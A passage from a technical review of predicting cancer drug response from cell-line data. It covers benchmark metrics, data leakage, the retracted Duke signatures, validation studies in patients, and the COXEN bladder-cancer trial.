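Bernett and colleagues defined a normalised R² to measure what a model adds to a prediction based on averages. They subtract that prediction from both the measured value and the model's prediction, then calculate R² on what is left. In the six-number example, subtracting the drug averages leaves measured values of −1, 0 and 1 for each drug. The model that predicts only the averages is left with zeros, so its normalised R² is 0. The model that ranks the lines backwards scores −3, because its total squared error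 is four times the total variation in the measured values.

On unseen cell lines, the tuned random forest had a normalised R² of 0.19, meaning it explained only 19% of the differences between lines in their response to the same drug. No other model beat it, and DIPK had 0.11. Ordinary R² is much higher because it also includes differences between drugs. If drug averages explain 67.5% of all the variation and a model explains 19% of the remaining 32.5%, its ordinary R² is about 0.74.

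On random pairs in the same benchmark, adding the cell-line averages raised R² from 0.675 to 0.736, which is about 19% of what the drug averages had left unexplained and matches the forest's 19%. So a full gene-expression profile seems to provide roughly as much information about a new line as knowing how well it survives drugs in general. Some of what the forest learned may be which cells are hard to kill with any drug, and that would be of limited help in matching a patient to a particular one.

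Even a perfect model would not reach a normalised R² of 1, because part of the remaining variation is measurement noise. The models therefore capture more than 19% of the predictable variation, though it isn't clear how much more. Bernett and colleagues also acknowledge that their search for good settings may have been too coarse for the deep networks, and they included only three published models. A better-tuned network might outperform the forest, but its predictions would still need to be much more accurate before they could be used to choose treatments.

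Normalised scores fell further when the test set contained only unseen tissues. The forest's normalised correlation dropped from 0.43 to 0.29, and every model's normalised R² was below 0.08. The forest's ordinary scores barely changed because the drug averages still kept them high. Evidently, the models' predictions for unseen lines had relied partly on each line's cancer type, which a doctor already knows. On unseen drugs, no model did significantly better than the averages.

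Adding other kinds of molecular data to gene expression didn't help much. Bernett and colleagues shuffled one type of input at a time between cell lines and retrained the models. Shuffling gene expression lowered the scores considerably. In a random forest that also used mutations, copy numbers and chemical marks on the DNA, shuffling any of those made little difference.

### From one screen to another

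A model's score can also depend on how the laboratory produced the data. Bernett and colleagues tested this by applying models trained on CTRP version 2 to cell lines from CTRP version 1 and CCLE that were not in the training data. All three datasets use the same molecular profiles, so the main systematic difference was how the laboratories tested the drugs. The correlations were still considerably lower than within CTRP version 2. They fell further on the two GDSC datasets, where gene expression came from microarrays instead of RNA sequencing.

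In *Benchmarking Community Drug Response Prediction Models*, Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2025) compared models more systematically. They trained six models on each of five screens and tested every model on all five, using the area under the dose-response curve as the outcome. Within a single screen, the models' average R² ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. When the models were tested on a different screen, it was much lower and often negative, which means that predicting the new screen's average every time would have produced smaller errors.

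The strongest model when trained and tested on the same screen was a neural network called UNO. Its R² was 0.84 within CTRP and 0.63 when it was trained on CTRP and tested on CCLE. Another network, HiDRA, scored nearly as well within GDSC1, with an R² of 0.72, but kept on average only 9% of that score on the other screens. Ranking the models on a single screen would not have shown this difference.

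CTRP was the best screen to train on. Models trained on the two smallest screens mostly scored near or below zero on other screens. Those two screens cover only 16 and 24 drugs, so the models had to make predictions for many drugs they had never seen, which DrEval shows they can't do.

Partin and colleagues split their data into random pairs and warn that this may have inflated the scores within each screen. Some of the apparent loss between screens may therefore come from a starting score that was too high. They also point out that GDSC1 used a different chemical to measure surviving cells, so part of the loss comes from the difference in tests. That part is a form of concept shift, and no choice of model can remove it.

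DrEval includes two datasets that are closer to patients. BeatAML2 contains drug tests on cells freshly taken from people with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. PDX_Bruna contains tests on cells from breast cancers grown in mice. Bernett and colleagues applied the models trained on CTRP to both datasets without adapting them, and performance fell more than it had between cell-line screens. On PDX_Bruna, some models still did better than the averages.

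These results are discouraging because both datasets avoid many of the difficulties of real treatment. They record how cells respond to known doses in a dish, not whether a patient's cancer shrank. But the comparison reflects technical differences as well as biological ones. For example, the PDX_Bruna expression data came from microarrays, while the models had been trained on RNA sequencing. Rescaling the data or retraining on a few samples might recover some of the lost performance.

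### Leakage

In a fair test, nothing about the test data influences the training. When something does, this is called leakage, and the score is usually too good. In *Widespread data leakage inflates accuracy and corrupts biomarker discovery in cancer drug response prediction* (2026), Asiaee, Strauch and colleagues audited 32 published methods of predicting drug response. The team's later paper, *Tissue-aware elastic net decomposition reveals shared and lineage-specific drug response biomarkers* (Strauch, Azinfar and colleagues, 2026), reports that the audit confirmed leakage in 23 of them, or 72%. Other researchers had cited those 23 methods more than 3,000 times in total.

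Leakage can occur when modellers choose genes. Most teams first narrow thousands of genes down to those that correlate with drug response. If they do this with all the cell lines and only then set some aside for testing, the test lines have already influenced which genes were chosen. Suppose there are 100 cell lines and 20,000 genes whose readings are pure noise. By chance, the best of these genes will have a correlation of about 0.4 with drug response across all 100 lines. A model built on such genes will appear to work on the test lines, because the genes were picked partly for how well they fit those lines, but it will fail on new ones. Modellers can prevent this by repeating the selection inside each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training lines.

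Test data can also leak into a neural network through the choice of when to stop training. The network trains in many passes over the data, and a modeller who stops when the test-set score is highest selects the version that benefited most from chance on those particular cell lines. Strauch and colleagues also count it as leakage when a team splits pairs of cell lines and drugs at random but claims that its model can handle new lines or drugs.

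*Today's Overview* (2026), an unsigned digest, gives the audit's estimate of how much the first problem matters. Choosing genes properly raised the average squared error by 16.6% across 265 drugs. For 36% of the drugs, the leaky and correct procedures had no selected genes in common. Anyone using the leaky version to find biomarkers would mostly have been following up noise.

Tissue-guided LASSO, a relative of the elastic net, chooses its settings separately for each tissue. Its original evaluation on cell lines used random pairs. In the later paper, Strauch and colleagues tested it again on whole unseen lines, with gene selection inside each round. It did worse than an ordinary elastic net for 264 of 265 drugs, and its average squared error was 13.8% higher. They used their own version of the method and were also presenting a rival method, so it would be worth having an independent group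 repeat the test. Their rival method improved on the elastic net for 245 drugs, by an average of about 5%. Gains in honest tests will probably usually be about that size.

### Whether simpler models transfer better

Many researchers prefer models that use few genes, partly because they expect these models to work better on new kinds of data. A small gene panel is also cheaper to measure and easier to interpret. Crawford, Chikina and Greene (2024) tested whether small models transfer better between cell lines and tumours.

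Their models used a sample's gene expression to predict whether it had a mutation in a given cancer gene. Mutation status is easier to study than drug response because it is known for thousands of samples and means much the same thing in a tumour as in a dish. They used 9,074 tumours from TCGA and 1,402 cell lines from CCLE, and built separate models for about 70 genes. Each model was a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty. The stronger the penalty, the fewer genes stay in the model.

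For each cancer gene, Crawford and colleagues chose two models using held-out samples from the training source. One had the best score. The other was the smallest model that scored within one standard error of the best, a common rule of thumb. The best models typically used around 100 genes and the small ones around 10. The team then tested both models on the other source.

| Direction of transfer | Best model ahead | Small model ahead | Same model chosen |
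|---|---|---|---|
| Cell lines to tumours | 30 | 25 | 11 |
| Tumours to cell lines | 37 | 24 | 10 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, so small models had no general advantage. The same was true when Crawford and colleagues held back whole cancer types within TCGA. Among neural networks, the smallest transferred poorly and medium-sized ones did well.

The direction of transfer mattered more than the size of the model. Most models trained on tumours did about as well on cell lines as on other tumours, but most of those trained on cell lines did worse on tumours than on other cell lines. One possible reason is that the training data included over six times as many tumours as cell lines. Another is that tumours vary more, both in their biology and in how hospitals collected them, so training on them covers some of the variation found in new samples.

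Crawford and colleagues advise testing a model directly on the kind of data where it will be used. If that is impossible, they recommend choosing the model that does best on held-out data, whatever its size. DrEval's results are compatible with this advice. A random forest beat a much more complex network there, but the reason to prefer the forest was its score on unseen cell lines, and a forest is not a small model. For drug response, this means comparing models on cell lines held out entirely from training, one drug at a time, and using only the training data at every step of gene selection.

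## Applying a cell-line model to patients unchanged

The simplest way to use a cell-line model in the clinic is to fit it on cell lines, enter the gene readings from a patient's biopsy, and act on the prediction. Many teams first rescale the patients' readings to resemble the cell-line data (covered in a later section), but they don't train the model on patients' outcomes. Researchers have tested this approach since at least 2006. Some models rank patients better than chance for some drugs, but so far the improvement over chance has been too small or uncertain to guide treatment.

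### The Duke signatures

The approach first became well known through results that turned out to be false. In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a method for turning NCI-60 data into "signatures" of drug sensitivity. For each drug they picked the most sensitive and most resistant cell lines, found the genes whose expression differed most between the two groups, and built a classifier from those genes. They reported success with seven common chemotherapy drugs. Three trials at Duke then used such classifiers to help choose chemotherapy for people with breast or lung cancer. The trials had enrolled 127 patients by July 2010, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Gene Expression–Based Tests Developed at Duke University and Used in Clinical Trials*.

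Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston also wanted to use the method, and two statisticians there, Baggerly and Coombes, tried to reproduce it. Their 2009 paper, *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, showed that the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels in the doxorubicin training data were reversed. One of the cell lines labelled sensitive had a name that stood for resistance to the drug. A classifier trained on such labels would recommend doxorubicin for the patients least likely to benefit from it.

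The test data for doxorubicin were also faulty. They supposedly came from 122 leukaemia patients, but only 84 of the samples were distinct. One sample appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. For two other drugs, the published gene lists were off by one row and so named the wrong genes.

Two of the trials stopped in October 2009, restarted four months later, and stopped for good in 2010. The third ended in February 2011. By then Duke had rechecked some of the patient data and found wrongly labelled outcomes. With the right labels, two of the signatures did not predict response, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Journal retracts paper based on withdrawn work* (2011).

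The US Office of Research Integrity concluded in *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) that Potti had altered data to make predictors look more accurate, for example by reversing the responder status of 24 of 133 subjects. The document lists nine retracted papers. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The Duke results are not evidence about distribution shift, because a classifier trained on swapped labels would fail even if tumours behaved exactly like cell lines, and a good score on falsified data doesn't show that a model works. The case does show why it matters to test a locked model, meaning one whose inputs, formula and cut-off are fixed beforehand. The Institute of Medicine found that the Duke team had used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours, so the team could not have been testing a single locked model.

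### A black-box test

Baggerly and Coombes later helped to run a much better test of the same idea, reported in *Independent Validation of a Model Using Cell Line Chemosensitivity to Predict Response* (Wang, Baggerly and colleagues, 2013). The Medical Prognosis Institute (MPI), a Danish company, had its own method for building sensitivity scores from the NCI-60 and wanted to keep the details private. The MD Anderson team chose the patient datasets and sent MPI only the names of the drugs. MPI built a model for each drug and sent it to the team as locked code. The team then ran the code and compared the scores with the patients' outcomes.

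Most of the datasets were public, so MPI could have seen the outcomes, although it had not used them to develop its models. MPI also gave the MD Anderson team financial support, and three MPI staff were co-authors. These problems would be more worrying if the results had been good, but they were lukewarm.

Suitable patient data was hard to find. The MD Anderson team wanted at least 100 people with the same cancer and treatment, and a recorded outcome for each. It searched the main public archive of gene-expression data and found 203 studies with at least 100 samples measured on the right kind of chip, but only 23 met its conditions. Many of the others had no tumour samples, or left out the patients' treatments or outcomes.

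MPI also required that, for every drug a patient received, the GI50 vary more than tenfold across the NCI-60 and take at least ten distinct values. If all the cell lines respond to a drug in much the same way, a model can't learn what distinguishes a sensitive line from a resistant one. Only three of the 23 datasets passed. Common drugs such as tamoxifen and cyclophosphamide failed.

The first dataset covered 120 breast cancer patients who received epirubicin alone before surgery. The outcome was pathological complete response, which about 14% achieved. MPI's score had a ROC AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.79). A model using only tumour grade, tumour size and age had an AUC of 0.59, and adding the score raised this to 0.67, but the intervals overlapped heavily.

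Of the 109 patients with full clinical records, 15 had a complete response. Wang and colleagues labelled the patients with the highest predictions as likely responders. The clinical model alone identified 10 patients, one of whom had a complete response. With the score added, it identified 16, four of whom had a complete response. This improvement could easily be due to chance, and the model with the score still missed 11 of the 15 responders.

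The second dataset covered 130 people with Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all treated with the same four-drug combination. The cell-line model had a ROC AUC of 0.62, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.72. The International Prognostic Score, an existing score for this disease that counts how many of seven unfavourable features a patient has at diagnosis, also had a ROC AUC of 0.62 in these patients. A model using only age and stage reached 0.68.

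Treatment had succeeded for 82 of the 100 patients in Vancouver and 10 of the 30 in Nebraska. MPI's score worked in Vancouver, with a P value of 0.02. The P value here is the chance that a worthless score would separate successes from failures at least this well. In Nebraska it was 0.95, because patients whose treatment succeeded tended to have lower scores than the others. This may be bad luck, since there were so few patients. Readings from the two centres also differed for technical reasons. Correcting for this did not change the Nebraska result, but it raised the P value for all 130 patients from 0.02 to 0.06.

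**Leukaemia.** In 161 people with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, MPI's score had a correlation of −0.18 with how far the number of leukaemia cells in the blood had fallen three days after methotrexate treatment began. The correlation was in the right direction and statistically significant, but it accounts for only about 3% of the variation between patients. In a separate group of 92 patients, the score did not predict how long they stayed free of disease.

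MPI had also supplied a combined score, which added clinical facts to the gene-based score using weights the company had preset. For breast cancer, it subtracted points for being 50 or older and for having a large tumour. When Wang and colleagues fitted the weights to the patients, both came out positive. The fitted weights were too uncertain to show that age and size help, but the preset ones clearly didn't work here, as the combined score had a ROC AUC of 0.51, compared with 0.65 for the gene score alone. In Hodgkin lymphoma, the preset weights agreed better with the fitted ones, and the combined score reached 0.70, about the same as age and stage alone.

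Wang and colleagues concluded that the predictions were better than chance in all three diseases but added too little to change practice. They expected that better predictors would need training on patients as well as cell lines. They saw more promise in metastatic breast cancer, where doctors have few clinical features that predict response, so a modestly accurate score could add more.

### Ridge regression in four trials

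A year later, Geeleher and colleagues reported more encouraging results with a larger panel of cell lines and no secret ingredients. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the genes measured in both the cell lines and the patients, usually about 10,000.
2. Pool the two sets of readings, use ComBat to remove overall differences between them, and drop the 20% of genes that vary least.
3. Fit a ridge regression to the cell lines, which predicts a drug's IC50 from all the remaining genes.
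4. Apply the fitted weights to the patients' adjusted readings.

Step 2 uses the patients' gene readings but not their outcomes. The model therefore depends slightly on which patients are in the pool, and the full set of weights isn't final until the last patient's sample has arrived.

The team tested the method on the four suitable trials it could find:

| Drug | Disease | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
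| Docetaxel | Breast cancer | 24 | ROC AUC 0.81 |
| Cisplatin | Triple-negative breast cancer | 24 | No significant relationship |
| Bortezomib | Relapsed myeloma | 168 | ROC AUC 0.63 or 0.71, depending on the chip |
| Erlotinib | Lung cancer | 25 | Correlation of 0.64 with months until progression |

The docetaxel score of 0.81 is the highest, but it is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.99 if the 24 women split evenly between responders and non-responders. The model behind it was trained on cell lines from every type of cancer. When Geeleher and colleagues used only the 24 breast cancer lines, the predictions for responders and non-responders no longer differed, perhaps because 24 lines are too few to fit a model.

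In cross-validation on cell lines, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.32 for cisplatin and 0.35 for docetaxel, so nobody could have told from these scores that the cisplatin model would fail in patients. The failure may be due to the small number of patients. On average, predictions were most favourable for the three patients with a complete response and least favourable for the three with progressive disease. The trial's investigators hadn't found any gene that predicted response either.

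The bortezomib results are the best evidence because they cover 168 patients and were obtained despite poor conditions. The samples came from several sites, the raw data were unavailable, and the training panel contained only one myeloma line. The model still ranked responders above non-responders more often than not, and on one of the two chips, the nine patients with the most favourable predictions all responded.

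Geeleher and colleagues also compared their model with a 100-gene signature that the trial's investigators had trained on patients. In one arm of the trial, the signature classified 63% of patients correctly and the cell-line model 72%, or 51 of 71. However, Geeleher and colleagues chose the cut-off for their model that worked best on those same 71 patients. A fairly wide range of other cut-offs also beat 63%, so the cell-line model probably at least matched the signature. Matching it doesn't show that the model predicts well, because a signature trained on a modest number of patients can also predict poorly.

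Most of the IC50s for erlotinib, a targeted drug, were extrapolated, so the team instead trained a classifier, using 1,000 genes, to separate the 15 most sensitive cell lines from the 55 most resistant. The cell-line data alone justify this change, but the erlotinib result therefore doesn't test the method that worked for docetaxel and bortezomib.

A model could also succeed by identifying patients who would do well on any treatment. To check for this, the team applied the bortezomib model to 70 myeloma patients who had taken dexamethasone, and the erlotinib model to 37 lung cancer patients who had taken sorafenib. Neither model predicted the outcome. This suggests that each model's predictions were specific to its drug, although tests on so few patients could miss a moderate effect.

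### Many drugs at once

Transfer succeeded in three of the four trials, but four small trials are too few to show how often it works. Later studies therefore turned to TCGA, which covers more drugs.

*Tissue-guided LASSO for prediction of clinical drug response using preclinical samples* (2020) started with 979 GDSC cell lines and 531 TCGA tumours from patients who had taken any of 23 drugs. Only 12 of the drugs had enough patients to test, even though the minimum was only eight, including at least two responders and two non-responders. For each drug, the paper reports whether the predicted IC50s were significantly higher for non-responders than for responders.

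Ordinary LASSO and the elastic net passed this test for five of the 12 drugs, ridge regression for four, a simple neural network for two and a random forest for one. An earlier ridge model that used a cruder correction for technical differences passed for one of 11 drugs. Adding information about which genes interact improved some models' scores on cell lines but did not help in patients.

Tissue-guided LASSO passed for seven drugs, the most of any method but only two more than ordinary LASSO. One of the new successes, paclitaxel, had a P value of 0.048. The method also did worse than an ordinary elastic net when Strauch and colleagues retested it on unseen cell lines. Its lead in patients could easily be luck, particularly since the comparison included more than a dozen alternatives.

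Deep learning has not done clearly better. *A systematic assessment of deep learning methods for drug response prediction* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained six deep models on GDSC and applied them to TCGA patients who had taken any of 16 drugs, leaving out patients with recorded responses to several drugs. The best model was CRDNN, a fairly simple neural network trained on one drug at a time. It separated responders from non-responders for five of the 16 drugs.

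At least one of the six models succeeded for nine of the 16 drugs, but this count is inflated. If the models had no skill and their errors were independent, at least one would still succeed by chance for about four of the drugs. The count also fell from nine to seven when Shen and colleagues used a stricter form of ComBat that keeps patient data out of the training.

The models that did best on cell lines did not do best in patients. DrugCell, which uses only mutations, was among the most accurate on cell lines, but its ROC AUC in patients was below 0.5 for more than half of the drugs. Shen and colleagues noticed that the TCGA tumours had fewer recorded mutations than the cell lines, possibly because the two projects identified mutations differently.

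They also tried their models on the bortezomib trial. CRDNN barely reached significance (P = 0.047), and the next two models narrowly missed it. Geeleher and colleagues had obtained P values below 0.001 from the same trial with ridge regression. The two teams used different statistical tests, but these results don't suggest that a deep network transfers better than ridge regression.

A newer model, *GCNPath* (Yoon and Lee, 2026), had similar results. It condenses gene expression into activity scores for 292 biological pathways, which it passes to a neural network trained on GDSC. In a test on 399 TCGA patients and 11 drugs, it separated responders from non-responders for five of the drugs.

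Some of the differences were tiny. For temozolomide, the average predicted ln IC50 was 0.078 lower in responders (an IC50 about 8% lower), yet the reported P value was about one in eight million. Yoon and Lee trained ten copies of the model and did not average the copies' predictions. If they treated each copy's prediction as a separate observation in the test, they counted every patient ten times, and the P values are much too small.

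### How much the successes are worth

These results are best judged one drug at a time. For each of ordinary LASSO's 12 drugs, the table shows how many patients the result is based on and whether CRDNN also succeeded.

| Drug | Responders | Non-responders | P value, LASSO | Significant with CRDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisplatin | 111 | 25 | 0.00007 | Yes |
| Etoposide | 71 | 10 | 0.0008 | Yes |
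| Vinorelbine | 23 | 6 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Doxorubicin | 54 | 7 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Tamoxifen | 14 | 4 | 0.009 | No |
| Temozolomide | 11 | 84 | 0.09 | No |
| Bleomycin | 46 | 4 | 0.10 | No |
| Gemcitabine | 37 | 43 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Sorafenib | 2 | 13 | 0.19 | No |
| Bicalutamide | 14 | 3 | 0.34 | No |
| Paclitaxel | 74 | 28 | 0.62 | No |
| Docetaxel | 55 | 17 | 0.98 | No |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain LASSO's five successes. Across 12 drugs, a model with no predictive power would produce an average of 0.6 P values below 0.05. CRDNN, a very different kind of model, also worked for four of the five drugs.

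But the evidence for these successes is limited. Four of them came from tests with ten or fewer non-responders, and the tamoxifen test had only four. Only five drugs had more than ten responders and more than ten non-responders, and LASSO succeeded for only one of them, cisplatin. Both studies took their patients from TCGA, so the agreement between LASSO and CRDNN isn't independent confirmation.

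Many patients count towards more than one of the 12 drugs, so the results for each drug are not independent. The patient counts for the drugs add up to 756, but the dataset has only 531 tumours. Doctors often give cisplatin and etoposide together, for example. If a patient improves on both, the dataset records a success for each, so a model that predicts response to one drug will tend to predict response to the other.

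Cancer type is a bigger problem, because the patients had 17 types of cancer between them and a model can do well by recognising the types that usually respond. Testicular cancer, for instance, usually responds well to cisplatin and etoposide, and doctors can identify it without a gene-expression model. The cisplatin results fit this explanation, since models succeeded when the test mixed many cancers but the ridge model failed within triple-negative breast cancer. That trial had only 24 patients, so it isn't conclusive. Checking the explanation would mean repeating the TCGA tests within single cancer types, but most drugs have too few patients for that.

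The *DeepCCDS* test pooled responders across 25 drugs and also mixed cancer types. It was the largest of these tests, with 817 patients and 1,489 patient-drug pairs, but its size doesn't remove either problem.

Geeleher and colleagues got their best ROC AUC, 0.81, for docetaxel in 24 women. In the 72 TCGA patients who took the drug, LASSO's predictions tended in the wrong direction, and CRDNN's did not differ significantly between responders and non-responders. The models, cancers and definitions of response all differed, so the earlier result may have been correct for those women, but it evidently doesn't extend to docetaxel patients in general.

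Training on patients improved predictions for some of the drugs on which the cell-line models failed. Shen and colleagues trained neural networks directly on TCGA patients for the eight drugs with more than 80 patients each. These networks predicted response better than the cell-line models for temozolomide, paclitaxel and docetaxel. For temozolomide, the average ROC AUC in cross-validation was above 0.8. Response to fluorouracil and gemcitabine was hard to predict with either kind of model, which suggests that gene expression or TCGA's response records may not contain enough information about the effects of these drugs.

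All these tests also used data from patients whose treatment was already over. COXEN, another method based on cell lines, has been tested in a prospective trial, which the next section describes.

Even the cisplatin model, the most convincing case, is far from ready for clinical use. *Tissue-guided LASSO* breaks down ordinary LASSO's predictions for the 136 cisplatin patients, using the cut-off that gave the highest odds ratio. Of the 55 patients the model labelled sensitive, 53 (96%) responded. Of the 81 it labelled resistant, 58 (72%) responded. Although the odds ratio is 10.5, a doctor who withheld cisplatin from everyone labelled resistant would have spared 23 people a drug that didn't work for them and denied it to 58 who responded.

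## Prognosis and response to treatment

The cisplatin patients whom LASSO labelled sensitive responded more often than the rest, but this doesn't show that the model had detected sensitivity to cisplatin. Everyone in the comparison had taken the drug, so the patients labelled sensitive might have done better on any treatment.

A prognostic marker is a measurement that forecasts a patient's outcome whichever treatment they get. A predictive marker forecasts who benefits from one treatment rather than another, so doctors need it to choose between drugs. The table shows invented five-year survival rates for a trial that randomly assigns patients to an old or a new drug.

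| Marker | Reading | Old drug | New drug | Gain from new drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic | High | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Prognostic | Low | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Predictive | High | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Predictive | Low | 50% | 50% | None |

Among patients on the new drug, survival differs between high and low readings by 30 percentage points for the prognostic marker (70% against 40%) and by 25 points for the predictive marker (75% against 50%). From these results alone, the prognostic marker would look like the better guide to who should get the new drug, although the drug helps patients with high and low readings of that marker equally. Adding more patients on the new drug would not correct this impression.

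### Testing for an interaction

What separates the two markers is the last column of the table. If the gain from a treatment differs between patients with high and low readings, statisticians say there is a treatment-by-marker interaction. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual test fits a logistic regression to both arms of a randomised trial:

log odds of survival = b₀ + b₁ × drug + b₂ × marker + b₃ × drug × marker

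Here "drug" is 1 for the new drug and 0 for the old one, and "marker" is 1 for a high reading and 0 for a low one. The coefficient b₂ measures the marker's prognostic value, and b₃ measures the interaction between drug and marker. With the prognostic marker, the new drug multiplies the odds of survival by 1.56 in both groups, so b₃ is zero. With the predictive marker, the new drug triples the odds in patients with a high reading and leaves them unchanged in patients with a low one, so b₃ is the logarithm of 3.

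An interaction test checks whether a marker is predictive by comparing the treatment arms directly. Testing the marker in each arm separately and calling it predictive if it is significant in only one can mislead, because P values of 0.04 and 0.06 fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold even though the two arms may have almost identical results. However, if half the patients have a high reading, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall treatment effect of the same size.

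*A Randomized Phase II Study of Co-Expression Extrapolation (COXEN) with Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy* (2019), from the US cancer-trials network SWOG, reviews a study of 57 people with advanced bladder cancer. Median survival was 25.4 months for those whose tumours expressed little of the DNA-repair gene *ERCC1*, compared with 15.4 months for the rest. All 57 had received cisplatin, so nobody could tell whether low *ERCC1* expression made the drug work better or simply marked a milder disease.

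A trial of another marker, the protein p53, did have a comparison group. Earlier work had suggested that p53 was both prognostic and predictive. The investigators randomly assigned patients with p53-positive tumours to chemotherapy or observation after surgery, and the cancer came back equally often in both groups. Recurrence also did not depend on whether a tumour was p53-positive.

The best-known successes in predicting response are for drugs with a specific target. Breast cancers rarely respond to trastuzumab unless they make too much HER2, the protein it targets.

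### From killing cells to prolonging life

Like a two-arm trial, a drug screen compares treated wells with untreated wells of the same cell line, so an IC50 measures the effect of the drug. A patient's survival also depends on how fast the tumour would have grown without the drug, how far it had spread, how well the surgery went, and what treatments came later. Using a cell-line model to forecast survival therefore changes the outcome, Y, as well as the population.

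Patients who benefit more from a treatment can still have a worse prognosis. Suppose chemotherapy raises five-year survival from 40% to 60% in patients with fast-growing tumours, and from 80% to 85% in those with slow-growing ones. A model that identifies fast-growing tumours as more sensitive is right, since those patients gain four times as much. But among treated patients, the "sensitive" group has lower survival, so the model's labels would seem reversed if they were judged by survival curves.

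### How COXEN works

COXEN, short for "coexpression extrapolation", is a method for carrying drug-sensitivity signatures from one set of cancers to another. It was the work of Lee, Havaleshko and colleagues (2007), in *A strategy for predicting the chemosensitivity of human cancers*. The main steps are:

1. Find the genes whose expression best separates the NCI-60 lines that are sensitive to a drug from those that are resistant.
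2. Keep only the genes that have similar relationships with one another in human tumours.
3. Fit a model to the NCI-60 using the remaining genes, and apply it to a patient's tumour to get a score.
4. Choose a cut-off that divides favourable scores from unfavourable ones.

Step 2 keeps a gene only if its correlations with the other signature genes are similar in cell lines and tumours. Suppose a gene's correlations with three other signature genes are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 across the cell lines, and 0.7, −0.4 and 0.2 across tumours. The correlation between these two lists is above 0.99, so the gene stays. If the tumour figures were −0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the correlation between the lists would be about −0.65, and the gene would be removed. This step should remove some of the genes whose readings in a biopsy come mainly from stroma, because in tumours they will tend to rise and fall with other stromal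 genes instead of with the genes they correlate with in cell lines.

The tumours in step 2 can come from earlier patients with the same cancer, so the model can be locked before the first new patient arrives. COXEN's main attraction is that it doesn't need those earlier patients' outcomes. But a gene can be co-expressed with the same genes in cell lines and tumours and still have a different relationship with drug response in patients, which step 2 can't detect.

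Early results were promising. Lee and colleagues first predicted the drug responses of 40 bladder cancer lines, although the NCI-60 includes no bladder cancers. Among the ten most sensitive and ten most resistant lines, the predictions were right 85% of the time for cisplatin and 78% for paclitaxel. Leaving out step 2 made the cisplatin predictions significantly worse. In the 24-woman docetaxel trial that Geeleher and colleagues later used, COXEN classified 75% of the patients correctly, even though Lee and colleagues had to use NCI-60 data on paclitaxel, a closely related drug, in place of docetaxel data.

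Their other clinical test covered sixty women with breast cancer who had taken tamoxifen after surgery. The outcome was recurrence, because there was no record of whether the drug shrank their tumours. After five years, 88% of the predicted responders were free of disease, compared with 49% of the predicted non-responders. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that recurrence is a less direct measure of drug response. Since every woman took tamoxifen, the gap could also be purely prognostic.

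### The scores in the SWOG trial

SWOG's trial S1314 tested COXEN in people whose bladder cancer had grown into the muscle but had not visibly spread. These patients often have chemotherapy before surgery to remove the bladder. Doctors can choose between two standard regimens: GC (gemcitabine and cisplatin) and ddMVAC (methotrexate, vinblastine, doxorubicin and cisplatin, given at short intervals). The trial had a separate COXEN score for each regimen.

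These scores did use patient outcomes. According to SWOG's protocol, the developers built a score for each drug from cell lines, but settled on the final versions with the help of survival data from two groups of bladder cancer patients. They then combined the single-drug scores into a predicted chance of surviving five years. For GC the formula is

chance = exp(−(5λ)^0.896), where λ = exp(0.246 − 2.885G − 1.677C)

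G and C are the patient's percentiles on the gemcitabine and cisplatin scores, written as fractions. A patient at the 50th percentile on both has a predicted chance of about 51%, which rises to about 82% at the 80th percentile on both. The weights 2.885 and 1.677 came from just 36 patients in Quebec who had received GC. The MVAC formula came from a different group of 188 patients, and the developers checked it on another 54. They also used patient data to set the cut-offs.

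S1314 therefore did not test whether cell-line data are enough on their own. Because the developers had fitted the formulas to the survival of treated patients, the scores could have picked up prognosis instead of drug sensitivity. SWOG offers some evidence against this in the protocol. Among the 54 patients treated with MVAC, the MVAC score separated long from short survivors and the GC score did not. But all of these patients received MVAC, so the comparison doesn't show whether the MVAC score would work less well in patients on GC, which an interaction test would examine.

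### What the trial found

The trial randomised 237 patients between 2014 and 2017, without regard to their scores. Ten were ineligible. Another 60 had too little usable tissue, received fewer than three of the four cycles, or didn't have surgery in time, which left 167 for the main analysis. The team had expected to exclude far fewer. *Review of SWOG S1314*, which members of the team wrote, advises researchers planning similar trials to allow for excluding 30% or more of their patients.

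The main outcome was a pathological complete response, meaning no cancer in the removed bladder. The team also counted "downstaging", which includes patients who had some cancer left but none in the muscle.

| Score | Patients | Outcome | Odds ratio, favourable vs unfavourable (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC | GC arm (82) | Complete response | 2.63 (0.82 to 8.36) |
| MVAC | ddMVAC arm (85) | Complete response | 1.12 (0.42 to 2.95) |
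| GC | Both arms (167) | Complete response | 1.84 (0.88 to 3.83) |
| GC | Both arms (167) | Downstaging | 2.33 (1.11 to 4.89) |
| MVAC | Both arms (167) | Downstaging | 0.90 (0.46 to 1.75) |

Neither score significantly predicted complete response to its own regimen. The MVAC score appears to have no predictive value, but the GC score might have some. Its odds ratio is 2.63 after adjustment for tumour stage and general fitness, and about 1.8 from the raw counts. The trial was large enough to detect a 30-point difference in response rates, but the observed difference was 13 points, so a modest effect remains possible.

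The only significant association was between the GC score and downstaging, with both arms combined (P = 0.02). The plan allowed combining the arms if there was no interaction, but this was one of eight such analyses. If the scores had no predictive value and the eight tests were independent, at least one P value this low would occur about 15% of the time.

More importantly, the score did not favour its own regimen. Here are the results for the GC score in each arm:

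| Outcome | Treatment | Favourable GC score | Unfavourable GC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response | GC | 8 of 18 (44%) | 20 of 64 (31%) |
| Complete response | ddMVAC | 10 of 25 (40%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Downstaging | GC | 10 of 18 (56%) | 30 of 64 (47%) |
| Downstaging | ddMVAC | 18 of 25 (72%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |

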